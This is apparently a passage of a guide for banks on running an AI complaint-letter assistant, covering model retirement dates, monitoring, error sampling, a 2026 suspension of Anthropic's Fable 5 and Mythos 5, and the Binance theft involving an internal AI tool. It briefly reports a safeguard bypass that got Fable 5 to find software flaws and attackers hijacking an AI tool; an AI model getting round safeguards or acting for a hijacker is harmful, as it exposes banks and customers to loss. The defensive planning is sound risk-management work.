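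Agencies may have less time to test a replacement model. Microsoft expects to make one available about 90 days before the old model retires in its commercial cloud, but only about 30 days before in its government cloud. An agency can spend the first two months testing the replacement on invented cases in the commercial cloud, then test it on real files in the government cloud in the last month.

Retirement dates also depend on the host. Microsoft scheduled the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to retire on 1 October 2026, more than three months before OpenAI's shutdown of the model. Anthropic warns that Bedrock and Google's managed service set their own dates for its models. A bank that reads only the developer's page may therefore plan for the wrong deadline.

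Some sellers give customers extra time with a model that is being retired. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity after a shutdown. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* describes a period of extended access for older Bedrock models, during which the developer may charge more. Google postponed the retirement of one image model by more than five months, but announced this less than three weeks before the original date, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Microsoft refuses individual requests for extensions. A bank shouldn't plan on getting extra time.

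### Who watches the application

Monitoring duties depend on how the developer delivers the model, but in every arrangement the customer has to check whether the answers are right.

| Delivery | What the developer can see | What the customer must watch |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | Requests and replies, within the limits of the contract | Wrong answers, and misuse that looks normal to an outsider |
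| Managed service from a cloud company | Often only usage figures | Wrong answers and misuse, with a written agreement on which alerts the host handles |
| Private cloud or the customer's own machines | Nothing, unless the customer reports it | Everything, including security updates and attacks seen elsewhere |

Developers who can see requests mostly look for abuse, not wrong answers. Anthropic, for instance, required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate attempts to bypass its safeguards.

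When the developer cannot see how the assistant is being used, the bank has to assign monitoring to named people. Its security team can watch for attacks and unusual traffic, the complaints department can grade letters, and the application's owner can follow the developer's security notices. The owner also needs authority to suspend the assistant without waiting for a committee.

Checking a sample of letters will reveal a problem only after some delay. If specialists reread 20 letters a day at ten minutes each, they will spend three hours and 20 minutes a day on the work. If 1% of letters are seriously wrong, they will find the first one after five working days on average. By then the assistant will have written 4,000 letters, about 40 of them seriously wrong. Checking every refund and deadline with software would reveal those errors sooner and leave the specialists more time for letters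 that require judgement.

### Signs that the pre-launch estimate was wrong

Suppose the bank approved the assistant on the basis that no more than 0.2% of its letters contain serious errors. Specialists who check 500 random letters should then find, on average, at most one with a serious error. If the estimate is right, the chance of finding four or more is below 2%, so four, unlike one, would be a good reason to cut the volume and investigate.

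Other signs appear sooner but are harder to interpret. If staff suddenly correct many more drafts, the assistant has probably become worse or begun to receive harder complaints. If they correct fewer, the drafts may have improved, or staff may have stopped reading them. The bank can check whether staff are still reading the drafts by planting wrong ones again and comparing the share staff catch with the share they caught before launch.

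Running the same harmless questions every day can reveal changes that the seller did not announce. If a filter normally blocks two of 200 questions but blocks 12 one morning, and the bank has changed nothing, the seller has probably changed the filter. The bank should also compare each month's mix of complaints with the mix in its original test. If the share of fraud cases is growing, the bank can tell that the old error rate no longer applies before any customer affected by an error writes back.

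### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

None of the published notice periods protected customers on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These were its two most advanced models, released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all its customers because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

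Having a second cloud host did not help, because Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions, LBC reported. Anthropic's other models kept working, so a customer that had already tested its application on one of them could switch the same evening. Few banks probably depended on models that were three days old, but a similar order against an established model would affect many more applications.

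Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The suspension covered 12 weekdays, in which the complaint assistant would have drafted about 9,600 letters. If staff need 20 minutes to write each letter, the bank would have needed about 36 people to keep up. Most banks don't have 36 spare complaints specialists, so a realistic fallback plan needs a second model, preferably from another developer, that has passed the standing test set. The plan also needs to set out which letters staff should write first. In its framework, the OCC suggests that banks document and test arrangements for suspending and recovering their more consequential uses of AI.

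The suspension order had nothing to do with how well any customer's application worked, so good test results would not have prevented it. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led it to identify software flaws, and Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws.

Fable 5 also worked differently after it was redeployed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new request classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 notifies the user and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A bank that used Fable 5 to review code therefore had to measure how often this happened, test Opus 4.8 on the same work, and record which model wrote each answer. The bank's results from early June covered neither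 the new classifier nor Opus 4.8 as a substitute.

Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft had to wait longer for access. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal. A bank that had moved its work to another model had good reason to keep using that model until it had repeated its tests.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Cabral (2026) reported in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* that Binance's own investigation found the hackers had used one of its internal AI tools. This was one of several steps in the attack. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool was the only new element and that the other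 steps needed no AI.

That account, from a company with a reputation to protect, indicates that the tool played a part. It does not show that the theft would have failed without the tool, or that the model behind it made a mistake. A test of the tool's accuracy could have found no errors and still missed the danger.

A bank needs a separate test of what an attacker could reach after taking control of an assistant. The OCC's framework treats an agent's permissions and tools as part of the attack surface. The bank should repeat this test whenever it grants a new permission, and at regular intervals in between, because staff tend to add permissions more often than they remove them. The bank can't rely on the developer to notice a hijacking, since requests from a hijacked assistant come from an approved account and may look like ordinary work.

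After the theft, Binance rebuilt systems and cancelled credentials connected with the affected engineers. A bank can rehearse the same response and time it. Suppose the complaint assistant can issue refunds of up to £200, an attacker can trigger ten a minute, and staff need four hours to cut off the assistant's access. The bank could lose £480,000. A limit of £5,000 a day on total refunds, enforced by the payment system rather than the assistant, would cap the loss at that amount even if nobody noticed until the next morning.
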